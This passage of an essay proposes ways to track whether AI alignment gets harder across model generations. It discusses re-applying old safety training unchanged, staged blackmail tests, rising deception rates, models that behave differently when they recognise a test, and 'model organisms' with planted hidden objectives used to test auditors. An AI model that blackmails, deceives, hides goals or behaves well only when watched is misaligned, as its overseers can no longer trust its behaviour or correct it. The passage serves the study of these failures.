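The most informative test would be to apply a fix that works on one model, unchanged, to a more capable one. Developers normally adjust their safety training for each new model and publish the results afterwards, so those results don't show whether the old training would still have worked. They could first train the new model with the old method, measure how often it misbehaves, and then make changes. If alignment is fairly easy, the old method should work about as well each time. If the results before adjustment get worse with every generation while those after adjustment stay good, the problem is growing even though the final scores don't show it. Published evidence is mixed. The rate of blackmail in staged tests stayed near zero from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, but GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than the models before it.

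A second check is to make tests harder to recognise and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Opus 4.5 passed a version of this check in 2025. But a good result soon goes out of date, so developers would have to repeat the check on every major model.

Researchers can also create the problem on purpose. They train "model organisms", which are models with a known fault, and study them where they can measure success. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares this to biologists' use of fruit flies. Researchers can repeatedly test a failure in these models that would be too dangerous to repeat in a powerful system. Hubinger wants to use them to study long training on tasks that reward gaining power, before developers do much of it in earnest. The method's weakness is that a planted fault may be easier to find or remove than one that arises by itself.

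Researchers can also use model organisms to test auditors. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data. If researchers repeated this test with each generation of models, they could track the gap between the faults planted and the faults found, as coding engineers tracked the gap between their codes' performance and Shannon's limit. If the share of planted faults that auditors found fell from 90% to 70% and then to 40% over three generations, researchers would have a warning that hidden faults were getting harder to detect, while auditors could still find some of them.
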